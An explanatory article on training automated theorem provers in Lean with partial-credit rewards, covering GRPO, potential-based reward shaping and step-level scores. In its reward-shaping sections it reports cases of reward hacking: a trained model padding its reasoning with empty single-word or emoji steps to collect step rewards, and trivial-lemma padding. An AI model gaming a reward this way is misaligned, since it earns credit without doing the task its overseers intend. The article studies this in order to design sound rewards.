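# Intermediate progress signals for training automated theorem provers

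## Why is a finished proof often too rare a reward?

Automated theorem proving is the use of computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. Allen Newell and other pioneers of artificial intelligence wrote the first such programs in the 1950s (Chen and Jiang, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026). Many provers today are language models, neural networks that generate text piece by piece, and they write their proofs in a formal language. A second program, a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, then checks the proof. The result is also used to train the prover, as an outcome reward of 1 if the whole proof passes and 0 if it does not.

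A prover that never proves a given theorem receives a reward of 0 on every attempt and learns nothing from that theorem, however close some attempts came. Researchers have therefore tried giving partial credit. They have rewarded accepted proof steps, proved lemmas, proofs under an extra hypothesis, solutions to easier related problems and checked examples, and they have used scores from fixed rules or from other language models. For each of these, it is an open question whether earning partial credit makes a finished proof more likely.

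A small theorem is enough to show the differences. The target theorem, which is the statement we ultimately want to prove, is that 6 divides n³ + 5n for every natural number n. For example, when n = 4, the sum is 64 + 20 = 84, which is 6 × 14.

### A formal proof in Lean

The proof that 6 divides n³ + 5n for every integer n takes two lines on paper. The expression equals (n−1)n(n+1) + 6n. Of three consecutive integers, at least one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so 6 divides their product. It also divides 6n, and therefore the sum.

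A formal proof leaves no such step to the reader's good sense. It is a proof that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, in the description that Hales gives in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, the same argument looks like this, with one piece still missing:

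```
import Mathlib

theorem target (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n^3 + 5*n := by
  have h : 6 ∣ (n - 1) * n * (n + 1) := by
    sorry
  have e : n^3 + 5*n = (n - 1) * n * (n + 1) + 6*n := by
    cases n with
    | zero => simp
    | succ k => rw [Nat.add_sub_cancel]; ring
  rw [e]
  exact dvd_add h (dvd_mul_right 6 n)
```

The line that begins with `theorem` contains the statement, and the upright bar means "divides". Everything after `by` is the proof, a series of commands called tactics. A goal is a statement still to be proved, and each tactic either closes the current goal or replaces it with simpler ones. Here the first goal is the theorem itself, for an arbitrary n.

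The tactic `have h` introduces the lemma that 6 divides (n−1)n(n+1). The lemma becomes a subgoal, and once it is proved, the rest of the proof can use it under the name `h`. The tactic `have e` does the same for the algebraic identity. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean sets 0 − 1 to 0, and the proof of the identity must treat n = 0 as a separate case. Then `rw [e]` rewrites the goal with the identity, and the last line closes the goal with two facts from Mathlib, the community's library of formal mathematics, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems by Hales's count.

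In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. It closes any goal with only a warning, so the file above compiles although its lemma has no proof. This is useful for sketching an argument, but it makes successful compilation too weak a test for a reward. A training system also has to reject files with a leftover `sorry`, which it can detect by having Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on.

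Tactics can be long and intricate programs, but a mistake in one does little harm, because every tactic has to produce a low-level proof that the kernel checks. The kernel is the small part of Lean through which all proofs must pass, as Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026). He also reports a short spike of kernel bugs in 2026, so an outcome reward of 1 can in rare cases be wrong.

The kernel checks a proof against the statement as typed, which may differ from what its writer meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that introduces mathematicians to Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A prover that practises on this statement will always get a reward of 0, so the reward alone can't distinguish it from a true theorem that is hard to prove.

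### Provers in late 2026

Machines can now finish very long formal proofs. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, until then an open problem, which he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, after several independently written checkers had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In August Claude had already put a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, in 11 days and 13 million lines; Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the system behind it as a general-purpose internal research model. OpenAI, a rival company, published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model in October. Fewer than half came with Lean code, and Xena counts about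 38 cases in which that code does not state the paper's main theorem. The success of general models surprised experts. In March Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), gave a talk, *Lean*, in which he presented a compression library that an AI "with no special training for theorem proving" had proved correct. Little is known about how the laboratories trained their strongest models. Anthropic's account of the Fermat project covers the tools and the roughly six billion tokens of output, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists reasoning summaries, compute estimates and the number of problems attempted, but neither explains the training, so an outsider cannot tell whether partial credit played any part in it. The experiments that do disclose their training mostly use far smaller open models, so their scores are useful for comparing training signals but are a poor guide to what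 machines can prove.

### Training on outcome rewards

Expert iteration is the older and simpler of two common ways to improve a prover using binary rewards. The prover attempts a large set of statements, the checker tests each attempt, and the system keeps the proofs that pass. It then trains the prover on those proofs, which makes similar ones more probable, and repeats the process.

OpenAI used this method in 2022 for a prover in an earlier version of Lean. The team collected statements of varying difficulty by hand, without proofs. They selected the hardest ones for their similarity to problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of high-school olympiad problems in formal language. At first the prover could solve only a few of the collected statements. After eight rounds of search and retraining, it solved 41.2% of miniF2F, compared with the previous best of 29.3%.

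In expert iteration, a theorem adds nothing to the training data until the prover finds a proof of it. The prover can still prove it later, because practice on neighbouring theorems improves the prover in general, which is how the 2022 system improved. But this requires a set of problems that increase in difficulty without large gaps, and people had built that set for the 2022 project.

OpenAI explains why this is hard by comparing proving with two-player games such as Go. A program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so it wins some games and loses others at every stage of training. A prover faces a fixed statement, and if that statement is too hard, nothing in the set-up produces an easier one to try first. The space of moves is also infinite, since many tactics take a mathematical expression as an argument and the prover has to make it up. In the running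 example, the expression is (n−1)n(n+1). The prover can't pick it from a fixed list of moves, and if it doesn't generate the expression, it has to find another way to prove the statement.

The second method is reinforcement learning, in which the system adjusts the prover after each batch of attempts according to the rewards they earned. A widely used version is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each theorem the prover makes a group of G attempts, and attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, here 0 or 1. GRPO then gives every attempt an advantage, a number that measures how much better it did than its group:

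```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)
```

Here std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose one attempt in a group of 32 succeeds. The mean reward is 1/32 and the standard deviation is √31/32, about 0.174. The successful attempt gets an advantage of √31, about 5.6, and each of the 31 failures gets about −0.18, so a lone success has a large effect on the prover's training. If a fraction q of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1−q)/q) and each failure gets −√(q/(1−q)), so rarer successes get larger advantages.

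Now suppose that all 32 attempts fail. Every rᵢ equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the theorem contributes nothing to the update. (Many versions of GRPO add a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model, which can still change the model slightly but contains no information about the theorem.) The advantages are also 0 when all 32 attempts succeed, since every reward then equals the mean of 1, but this is harmless because the prover has little left to learn from that theorem.

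### How often a whole group fails

If a prover makes G independent attempts at a theorem and each succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1−p)^G. For p = 1% and G = 32, this is 0.99³², or about 72%. For p = 0.1% and the same G, it is about 97%.

| Chance of a proof per attempt | Groups of 32 without any proof | Attempts needed for an even chance of one proof |
|---|---|---|
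| 10% | 3% | 7 |
| 1% | 72% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | about 6,900 |

Suppose a prover has a 0.1% chance of proving each of 1,000 theorems on any one attempt. A pass with 32 attempts per theorem takes 32,000 attempts, and about 970 of the theorems will yield no proof and therefore no reward signal.

A prover can pick workable tactics at most steps and still rarely finish a long proof. One that picks a workable tactic 80% of the time and cannot recover from a bad one finishes a 20-step proof with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, and a 30-step proof with probability 0.12%. This model is crude, since real steps depend on one another and most theorems have more than one proof, but it shows why success falls so quickly with length. Ten more steps cut the success rate to about a ninth, although the prover is no worse at any single step.

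The obvious remedy is to make more attempts, as evaluations do. Researchers usually report pass@k, the share of theorems that a prover proves at least once in k attempts. The expected value for a single theorem is 1 − (1−p)^k, so the theorem with p = 1% counts as solved 28% of the time at k = 32 and 63% of the time at k = 100, even if the prover learns nothing between attempts. A pass@k score therefore means little without its k. Besides miniF2F, researchers most often report pass@k on ProofNet, which uses statements from undergraduate textbooks, and PutnamBench, which uses statements from the Putnam competition for university students in North America.

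During training, making more attempts is an inefficient way to deal with rare rewards. With each further row of the table, the prover needs about ten times as many attempts to find its first proof, and those attempts yield only that one proof.

Meanwhile the failed attempts are wasted, even though some are better than others. An attempt at the running example that consisted of a misspelt tactic would earn 0, and so would the file above, which is complete except for the `sorry`.

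### What the failed attempts may contain

A failed proof attempt can still produce a partial result that a checker can verify. Rewarding that result gives the prover a training signal when the outcome reward gives none, but the prover may then earn more from partial results than from proving theorems. The theory of reward shaping covers when a bonus avoids this problem. How valuable such a reward can be depends first on what the partial result proves.

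When Lean accepts a tactic, it confirms that the old goal holds if all the new ones do, but not that the new goals are true or any easier to prove. For example, a prover trying to show that 6 divides n³ + 5n might open with `induction n`, which splits the goal into the case n = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. Both new goals are true and feasible to prove. Going from k to k + 1 adds 3k(k + 1) + 6, which is divisible by 6 because k(k + 1) is always even. But Lean would also accept a step that replaces the original goal with "12 divides n³ + 5n", since every multiple of 12 is a multiple of 6. This new goal is false, because n = 1 gives 6, so the attempt can't succeed unless the prover undoes the step.

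A proved lemma is firmer progress. Once the prover has replaced the `sorry` in the file with a real proof, "6 divides (n−1)n(n+1)" is a theorem, and it stays true even if the rest of the attempt fails. But the prover still has to link the lemma to the target, which here takes the identity `e` and the two lines after it. If it never finds the identity, it has no proof of the target, and many true statements about n have no such link.

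In large projects, lemmas make up nearly all of the work. Anthropic reports that Claude proved 30,300 theorems on the way to Fermat's Last Theorem and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. Few were wasted, but the agents were following a published proof and knew in outline which lemmas they would need. There is no such plan for a theorem nobody has proved, and the share of useful lemmas could be much lower.

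The prover might also add a hypothesis, for example that n is even. Both n³ and 5n are then even, so only divisibility by 3 remains to be shown. The result is a complete proof of a weaker theorem, "if n is even, then 6 divides n³ + 5n", and the kernel checks it as strictly as any other. A second proof for odd n would complete the original theorem, because every natural number is even or odd. Mathematicians value conditional results of this kind. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out that large parts of number theory assume a generalised form of the Riemann Hypothesis. The value of such a result depends on the hypothesis. If the prover assumes that n is a multiple of 6, the proof is trivial and nearly all of the difficulty remains in the other cases.

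Checked examples are the easiest of these results to obtain. For n = 1, 2 and 3, the sum n³ + 5n is 6, 18 and 42, and 6 divides all three. Lean can confirm each case by calculation, but infinitely many cases remain open, and a false claim can pass the same test. For example, the formula n³ + 5n = 6n² − 6n + 6 is correct at 1, 2 and 3 but fails at n = 4, where the left side is 84 and the right side is 78. A failed check is more informative than a passed one because a single counterexample refutes the general statement, so the prover can stop trying to prove it.

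## When does a bonus for progress leave the goal unchanged?

Reward shaping means adding bonuses for progress to a reward that otherwise comes only at the end. In its best-known failure, from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles around the starting point, because part of every circle led towards the goal. Klassen (2016) uses the case in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* to show that a sensible bonus can make the wrong behaviour earn the most reward.

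### Ten lemmas or one theorem

A bonus for lemmas can fail in the same way. Suppose a prover may make up to ten moves per attempt. Proving the target theorem earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and each proved lemma earns 0.2. One policy, or rule for choosing the next move, always proves one useful lemma, such as "6 divides (n−1)n(n+1)", and then proves the theorem in 30% of attempts. Its expected reward is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Another policy proves a trivial lemma with each of its ten moves ("6 divides 6", "6 divides 12" and so on) and earns 2.0. Training on this reward would push the prover towards the second policy, which never proves the theorem.

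Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw this happen with a small language model that solved competition problems in ordinary language. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and added a score that another model gave to each step. Asked for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, …, the trained model wrote a few sensible steps and then a long run of steps that each contained only a single word or an emoji. The empty steps near the end scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but the model could keep adding more, and the total reached 146.42. The model also solved fewer problems than one rewarded only for correct answers.

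Rewarding only one lemma per attempt would stop the padding, which would then earn 0.2. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus can change which attempts earn more. For instance, a direct policy might skip the lemma and prove the theorem in 40% of its attempts. Its expected reward would be 0.4, less than the serious policy's 0.5, even though it proves the theorem more often.

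### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids these problems. It starts from a potential, a number Φ(s) for each state s of an attempt. For a prover, the state includes the open goals and the lemmas proved so far. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

```
F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

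Here γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 1, a late reward counts as much as an early one. A move to a state with a higher potential then earns a positive bonus, and the move back earns a negative bonus of the same size, so a path that returns to its starting state earns no net bonus.

To see what the bonuses do to a whole attempt, let it pass through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, let R_t be the original reward for the move out of s_t, and let U be the discounted sum of these original rewards. With the bonuses, the sum becomes

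```
U_Φ = Σ γ^t · [R_t + γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)]        (t = 0, …, N−1)

    = U + [γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)]
        + [γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)]
        + …
        + [γ^N Φ(s_N) − γ^(N−1) Φ(s_{N−1})]

    = U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)
```

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the bonuses sum to Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The starting state is the bare theorem, so Φ(s₀) lowers the total by the same amount whatever the prover does. If Φ(s_N) is 0, the bonuses shift the expected reward of every policy by the same constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, including which one is best.

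The same sum applies from any state in the middle of an attempt. If Q(s, a) is the expected reward for making move a in state s and following a given policy afterwards, the bonuses change it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every move available in s, so their ranking doesn't change. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) extends this to potentials that depend on the whole history of an attempt, provided the potential is bounded, the bonus uses the same discount as the reward, and the final potential is zero.

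Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one problem. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular problem, but showing this requires knowledge of that problem.

### The end of a failed attempt

The condition on the final potential is easy to overlook. According to Grześ's *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the 1999 paper treated goal states separately and did not discuss their potential. His counterexample has two final states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10, and the second gives no reward and has potential 1,000. With the bonus, entering the first is worth 100 + 10γ and entering the second is worth 1,000γ, so the learner prefers the second for any γ above 10/99. The term γ^N Φ(s_N) causes this, because the final state depends on the learner's moves.

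Grześ therefore sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops, including when it runs out of time. For a prover, the potential must drop to zero after a finished proof, a fatal error or the last permitted move, no matter how many lemmas the prover has proved. The same state can keep its usual potential in another attempt that continues past it.

In the ten-lemmas example, let γ be 1 and let the potential be 0.2 times the number of lemmas proved, dropping to 0 when the attempt ends. The padding policy earns a bonus of 0.2 on each of its first nine moves, 1.8 in all. Its tenth move ends the attempt, so the bonus for that move is −1.8 and the total is 0. The serious policy earns 0.2 for its lemma and loses 0.2 when the attempt ends, with or without a proof, which leaves the 0.3 from the theorem itself.

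| Policy | Theorem only | 0.2 for each lemma | 0.2 for the first lemma | Potential, zero at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding: ten trivial lemmas | 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Serious: one lemma, then the theorem in 30% of attempts | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Direct: no lemma, the theorem in 40% of attempts | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the potential had kept its value at the end, the bonuses would have added up to 0.2 per lemma, as in the second column. The flat lemma bonus was already a difference of potentials, and it went wrong only because nothing cancelled it at the end.

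Some recent papers still use a final potential that isn't zero. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims that its bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but its bonuses add up to the score that a model gives the finished response. That score is the final potential, and it is generally not zero, so a response can earn more reward by scoring higher even if its outcome is no better.

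A learned potential raises a further problem because it changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a 2012 result by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko that the guarantee still holds under such changes. *Length Value Model* (2026), however, warns that the standard guarantee does not apply directly when the system updates the potential and the policy together. The derivation above only needs each Φ(s_t) to have the same value both times it appears. Freezing the potential during each attempt ensures this, although the bonuses still change between training rounds.

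### The chance of a finished proof as a potential

Any potential that is zero at the end preserves the order of policies, even if its other values are random. The choice of potential does affect how quickly the prover learns. In experiments, Ng and colleagues used potentials that roughly estimated how much reward was still to come. In one task, a program had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to a goal, and the potential rose with each flag. The flags were intermediate steps, as lemmas are in a proof, but the researchers knew in advance which flags the program needed.

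Klassen explains why such estimates help. If Φ(s) is exactly the reward that the best policy can expect from s onwards, then with the bonus included, a best move is worth 0 and any other move is worth less. The learner therefore gets feedback on a mistake immediately rather than at the end of the attempt.

When the only reward is 1 for a finished proof, the expected reward from a state is the probability that the attempt ends in a proof. For a perfect prover, this probability is 1 if a proof is still reachable and 0 otherwise. Lean would accept the step to the false goal "12 divides n³ + 5n", but the step lowers the probability from 1 to 0 and so earns a bonus of −1.

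Nobody has a perfect prover to compute this potential with, so researchers estimate how often an actual prover finishes from a given state. They have it try to complete the proof many times and count the successes. Suppose a prover finishes 2% of its attempts from the bare theorem. The rate rises to 10% once it has stated the lemma about (n−1)n(n+1), to 40% once it has proved the lemma, and to 90% once it has the identity that links the lemma to the theorem. Each step's progress is the change in this rate, so these three steps earn 8, 30 and 50 percentage points. Proving that 6 divides 12 doesn't change the rate, so it earns no bonus.

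In *QEDCartographer*, Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues (2025) use a learned value of this kind but give no bonus for it. Their system for the proof assistant Rocq (then called Coq) estimates how far each unfinished proof is from completion and extends the most promising one. They chose this partly because hand-made bonuses in earlier work had led models to trigger the same bonus repeatedly. The system proved 21.4% of about 12,000 test theorems, against 19.8% for the best earlier tool of its type. The gain is modest, but the estimate is used only to guide the search, so the prover can't earn reward from it.

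### What remains after a failed attempt

A potential gives no lasting credit for an unfinished proof. If the prover proves the lemma and then runs out of moves, it gains 0.2 for the lemma and loses 0.2 when the attempt ends. Its total is the same as for an attempt consisting of one misspelt tactic.

In GRPO, all attempts in a group start from the same theorem, so the bonuses shift all their totals by the same Φ(s₀). Subtracting the group's mean removes this shift, and the standard deviation does not change. The advantages are the same as they would be without the bonuses, and a group of 32 failures still contributes nothing. A GRPO system can benefit from a potential only if it uses the bonuses in another way, and then the guarantee may no longer hold. *TACO* (2026), for example, which trains language models to use tools, applies its potential differences through GRPO's group normalisation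 and calls the theorem a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end guarantee.

A potential can speed up algorithms that learn a value for each move and update it before the attempt is over. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial value estimates come from the potential. If the potential is well chosen, the learner tries promising states early and may find its first proof sooner. If it never finds a proof, the estimates drift towards the true value of zero and the effect of the bonuses fades.

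### Credit for the step that made progress

To learn from a failed attempt, a system has to credit the good steps even though the attempt earned nothing. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) brought this idea to language models in *Rewarding Progress*, proposing that each step be rewarded by how much it changes the probability of reaching a correct answer. Earlier automatic step rewards had mostly measured the probability itself, and the paper reports that they improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%.

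They measure the change with a second model, called here the helper, rather than with the model in training. Standard reinforcement learning already credits a step with how much better it did than expected from that state, so adding the training model's own progress would make the update larger without changing its direction. That progress is also uninformative on hard problems, where the model's chance of success is close to zero before and after almost any step.

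The helper must not be too weak or too strong. If it fails from every starting point, or succeeds from every one, the bonus measures little progress. Setlur and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which a model had to produce a hidden sequence. They could set the helper's strength to any value. The model began at a strength of 5, and the bonus helped only when the helper's strength was between 8 and 15.

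One simple helper is the original model with K tries instead of one, so its chance of success is the pass@k value, 1 − (1−p)^K, where p is the chance of success on a single try. Suppose K = 4. If a step raises p from 1% to 5%, the helper's chance rises from about 4% to 19%, so a 4-point gain becomes a 15-point gain. If a step raises p from 80% to 95%, the helper's chance rises from 99.8% to almost 100%, a gain of less than 0.2 points.

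Setlur and colleagues credit each bonus only to the step that earned it, so the bonuses can reward a step in a failed attempt. If they had also added up all later bonuses, the intermediate terms would have cancelled, leaving the final outcome minus the helper's chance of success at the start. The final potential is 1 for a correct answer, which is harmless because it only enlarges the outcome reward. Crediting steps separately removes the guarantee that the bonuses leave the goal unchanged. For example, suppose the trained model has a 50% chance of success after step X and 45% after step Y, while the helper's chance stays the same after X and rises by 20 percentage points after Y. If both quantities have equal weight, Y scores 0.65 and X only 0.50, so training favours the step from which the model succeeds less often. Setlur and colleagues' analysis therefore requires that the helper not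 rank steps too differently from the model in training.

The trade was worthwhile in experiments that trained versions of Google's Gemma model with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers. Accuracy after training was more than 7% higher than with an outcome reward, and the models reached the outcome-reward level with about a sixth of the training data. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better helper for both sizes. With a search guided by the same rewards, the trained model also solved problems in 16 or 32 tries that its predecessor had failed to solve in 256. When the reward was a strong helper's probability of a correct answer, instead of the change in that probability, the trained models only rephrased the question, because the helper could still answer it.

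These results concern short numerical answers from small models from 2024, and they don't show that the method works when the model has no initial successes. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reimplements the method with a helper that gets four tries, and estimates the helper's chance of success by sampling completions. On a problem where every completion fails, the estimate is zero before and after each step, so no step earns a bonus for progress.

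Later work has mostly looked for other ways to measure progress. *AgentPRM* (2025) scores an agent's steps by the chance of success and by how much each step changes that chance. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) needs no separate scoring model. It compares a step's probability under the model before and after training, and uses the ratio to choose among finished attempts. *SHAPE* (2026) builds its step rewards from a potential with a discount that varies with length, a case the original theorem does not cover. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) derives its potential from the estimated probability that no step so far is wrong. The step rewards add up to the logarithm of the final estimate, so a wrong solution loses little reward if that estimate is high.

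Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, apply the idea to formal proofs. Their ideal potential is the probability that a partial Lean proof will be completed, which drops to zero at the first error. They do not estimate this probability, but give each tactic a fixed score that depends on Lean's error messages and on whether the whole proof succeeded. They note that one can write the scores along any single attempt as differences of a potential, by working backwards from zero at the end. However, this is true of any rewards, and the theorem requires one potential that holds for every attempt. Their scheme has no such potential, because the same opening tactic scores higher in an attempt that later succeeds than in one that later fails. Kim and Yun claim no formal guarantee and use the theorem only as a guide to the design.

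### Three meanings of partial credit

So far, partial credit has meant a bonus given during a single attempt to prove a fixed theorem. The theorem on potentials applies to these bonuses if they have the right form and cancel at the end.

A system can also treat a partial result as a task of its own. It takes "6 divides (n−1)n(n+1)" from the failed attempt, adds it to the list of training theorems, and gives a reward of 1 for a proof and 0 otherwise. The prover keeps what it learns even if nobody ever proves the target. The theorem on potentials does not apply, because this changes the set of tasks, not the bonuses within a task. Experiments would have to show whether practice on the lemma helps with the target. Padding with trivial lemmas is also less rewarding here under GRPO, because a lemma that every attempt proves gives every attempt an advantage of zero. In expert iteration, proofs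 of trivial lemmas can still fill up the training data.

*From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) combines the two arrangements for problems with checkable answers. The model answers several subproblems of a hard problem in one response, and each answer gets its own score of 0 or 1. To prevent the model from skipping ahead, only the correct answers before the first wrong one count. If the first, second and fourth of four answers are correct, the model gets credit for two.

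Finally, a system may reward a conjecturer, a model that invents statements for the prover to practise on. The conjecturer might earn a reward when its statement is neither trivial nor too hard for the prover. The theorem on potentials doesn't apply here, because it compares a shaped reward with an original one, and a conjecturer has no original reward. Its designers have to decide what makes a statement worth proposing.

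## What is gained by rewarding single proof steps?

Most failed proof attempts contain some tactics that Lean accepts. Rewarding single steps can give credit for these tactics without a human judge, because Lean reports whether it accepts each tactic and which goals remain open afterward.

These reports show whether a step is valid, but a valid step may not help finish the proof. Some researchers have used the reports as rewards anyway and measured how much the prover improved. Others have trained a model to estimate how far an unfinished proof is from completion.

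### Three scores for a tactic

Kim and Yun read their rewards off Lean's error messages. Each tactic gets one of three scores:

```
  1      if the whole proof passes
 −0.05   if the proof fails, but Lean finds no error up to and including this tactic
 −0.10   if the proof fails, and this tactic or an earlier one contains an error
```

The third score includes a rule called first-error propagation, which treats every tactic after the first error as an error too, even if Lean accepts it. Kim and Yun argue that the model wrote those later tactics as the continuation of an invalid proof. The rule can penalize correct steps. If the prover fills the `sorry` in the Lean file for the running example with a tactic that fails, the identity `e` and the two lines after it each score −0.10, although they are still correct because they need only the statement of the lemma. Even so, results on miniF2F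 and ProofNet were 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points lower without the rule.

The system then subtracts the share of attempts in the group that succeeded, and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage:

```
advantage at the first token of a tactic = GRPO advantage + (score − share of successes)
advantage at every other token           = GRPO advantage
```

Language models write text in pieces called tokens, and the first token of a tactic is usually its name, such as `have` or `rw`. Kim and Yun give the extra credit to that token because the name determines what kind of step follows. At 64 samples per problem, this version solved 59.2% of miniF2F, compared with 57.8% when every token of the tactic got the credit and 57.5% when only the last one did. But choosing the name is often the easy part. In `have h : 6 ∣ (n - 1) * n * (n + 1)`, the hard part is finding the expression, and the step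 score affects only `have`.

### An accepted tactic in a failed proof

Kim and Yun trained with four attempts per theorem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all four fail in about 96% of groups, and the prover learns nothing from those groups under ordinary GRPO. The share of successes in such a group is 0, so with step scores, the advantage at the first token equals the score itself. The prover still learns something from these groups because the system does not compare the step scores with their group average.

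The scores can train the prover to write valid Lean, but they contain no information about which valid steps help. An accepted tactic gets −0.05 and a rejected one −0.10, so training discourages both, the rejected one twice as strongly. Opening with `induction n` scores −0.05, and so does the step to the false goal "12 divides n³ + 5n". If the prover proves the lemma about (n−1)n(n+1) and then fails to use it, every tactic in the lemma's proof also scores −0.05.

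When some attempts succeed, an attempt's outcome matters far more than whether Lean accepts a single tactic. The table shows the combined advantage at the first token.

| Successes among four attempts | Tactic in a successful proof | Accepted tactic in a failed proof | Rejected tactic, or any tactic after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 2.48 | −0.88 | −0.93 |
| 3 | 0.83 | −2.53 | −2.58 |
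| 4 | 0 | none | none |

In a group without a proof, the scoring also makes it slightly better for the prover to run out of time than to fail quickly. If Lean needs more than 15 seconds to check an attempt, the system counts it as a failure and sets all its tactic scores to 0. The slow attempt then has an advantage of 0, while a quick failure gets −0.05 or −0.10. The average proof length stayed stable during training, so there is no sign that the prover exploited this difference.

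Kim and Yun give an example of accepted steps that make no progress. Problem 1 of the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all functions f on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). Their trained prover substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic that cannot handle an unknown function. Lean reported its first error at `omega`. The substitutions were valid, so they did not receive the larger penalty, even though they brought the prover no closer to a proof.

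### How much the scores helped

The experiments used two open provers with 7 billion parameters and 10,000 training examples. These are the results for one of them, STP-Lean, in per cent with standard deviations:

| Training | miniF2F, 32 samples | miniF2F, 64 samples | ProofNet, 32 samples | ProofNet, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 55.9 ± 0.2 | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 17.2 ± 0.0 | 19.1 ± 0.4 |
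| Outcome reward only | 55.7 ± 1.0 | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 17.4 ± 0.6 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| Outcome reward and step scores | 57.1 ± 0.8 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 18.6 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| The same, with −0.10 for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7 ± 0.2 | 58.7 ± 0.8 | 17.6 ± 0.6 | 18.1 ± 0.6 |

Training with both step scores and outcome rewards raised STP-Lean's miniF2F score from 56.7% to 59.2% at 64 samples, but outcome rewards alone account for almost half of that gain. The step scores added 1.3 points over outcome-only training, or about three of the benchmark's 244 test problems. On ProofNet, they added about two problems at 32 samples and none at 64. The other prover, a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, gained between 0.4 and 1.0 points over outcome-only training, with standard deviations of up to 0.8. The step scores cannot replace the outcome reward, since STP-Lean trained with step scores alone reached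 56.8% on miniF2F at 64 samples, about the same as before training.

The last row of the table makes it doubtful that the gain comes from Lean's verdicts on single tactics. That version gives all tactics in a failed proof the same score, so the score depends only on whether the whole proof passed. It still beat outcome-only training on miniF2F, by 2.0 points at 32 samples and 0.8 at 64. Much of the miniF2F gain may therefore come from the extra weight on tactic names, or from the penalty in groups where every attempt fails. On ProofNet this version did about one point worse than the full scheme. The verdicts may help there, but the difference is again about two problems.

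### Do the scores form a potential?

Kim and Yun's scores do not come from a single potential, even with the final potential set to zero. The scores in a successful proof with five tactics add up to 5, which would require a starting potential of −5. The scores in a failed attempt with two accepted tactics and one rejected tactic add up to −0.2, which would require a starting potential of 0.2. Both attempts start from the same bare theorem, which can have only one potential.

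The scores in a successful proof with 20 tactics also add up to 20, so rewarding the total would favour padding. The scheme limits this by crediting each score only to its own tactic. When Kim and Yun also credited each tactic with later rewards, the result on miniF2F at 64 samples was 57.5% instead of 59.2%.

In one model, the ideal potential, meaning the chance of completing the proof, rises with every accepted tactic until the first error. The step to "12 divides n³ + 5n" is a counterexample to this claim, because Lean accepts the step but the resulting goal cannot be proved.

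### Counting the open goals

Lean also reports how many goals are open, and a proof is complete when none are left. Rewarding a prover for reducing this number might therefore seem closer to the aim of completing a proof than rewarding it for avoiding errors.

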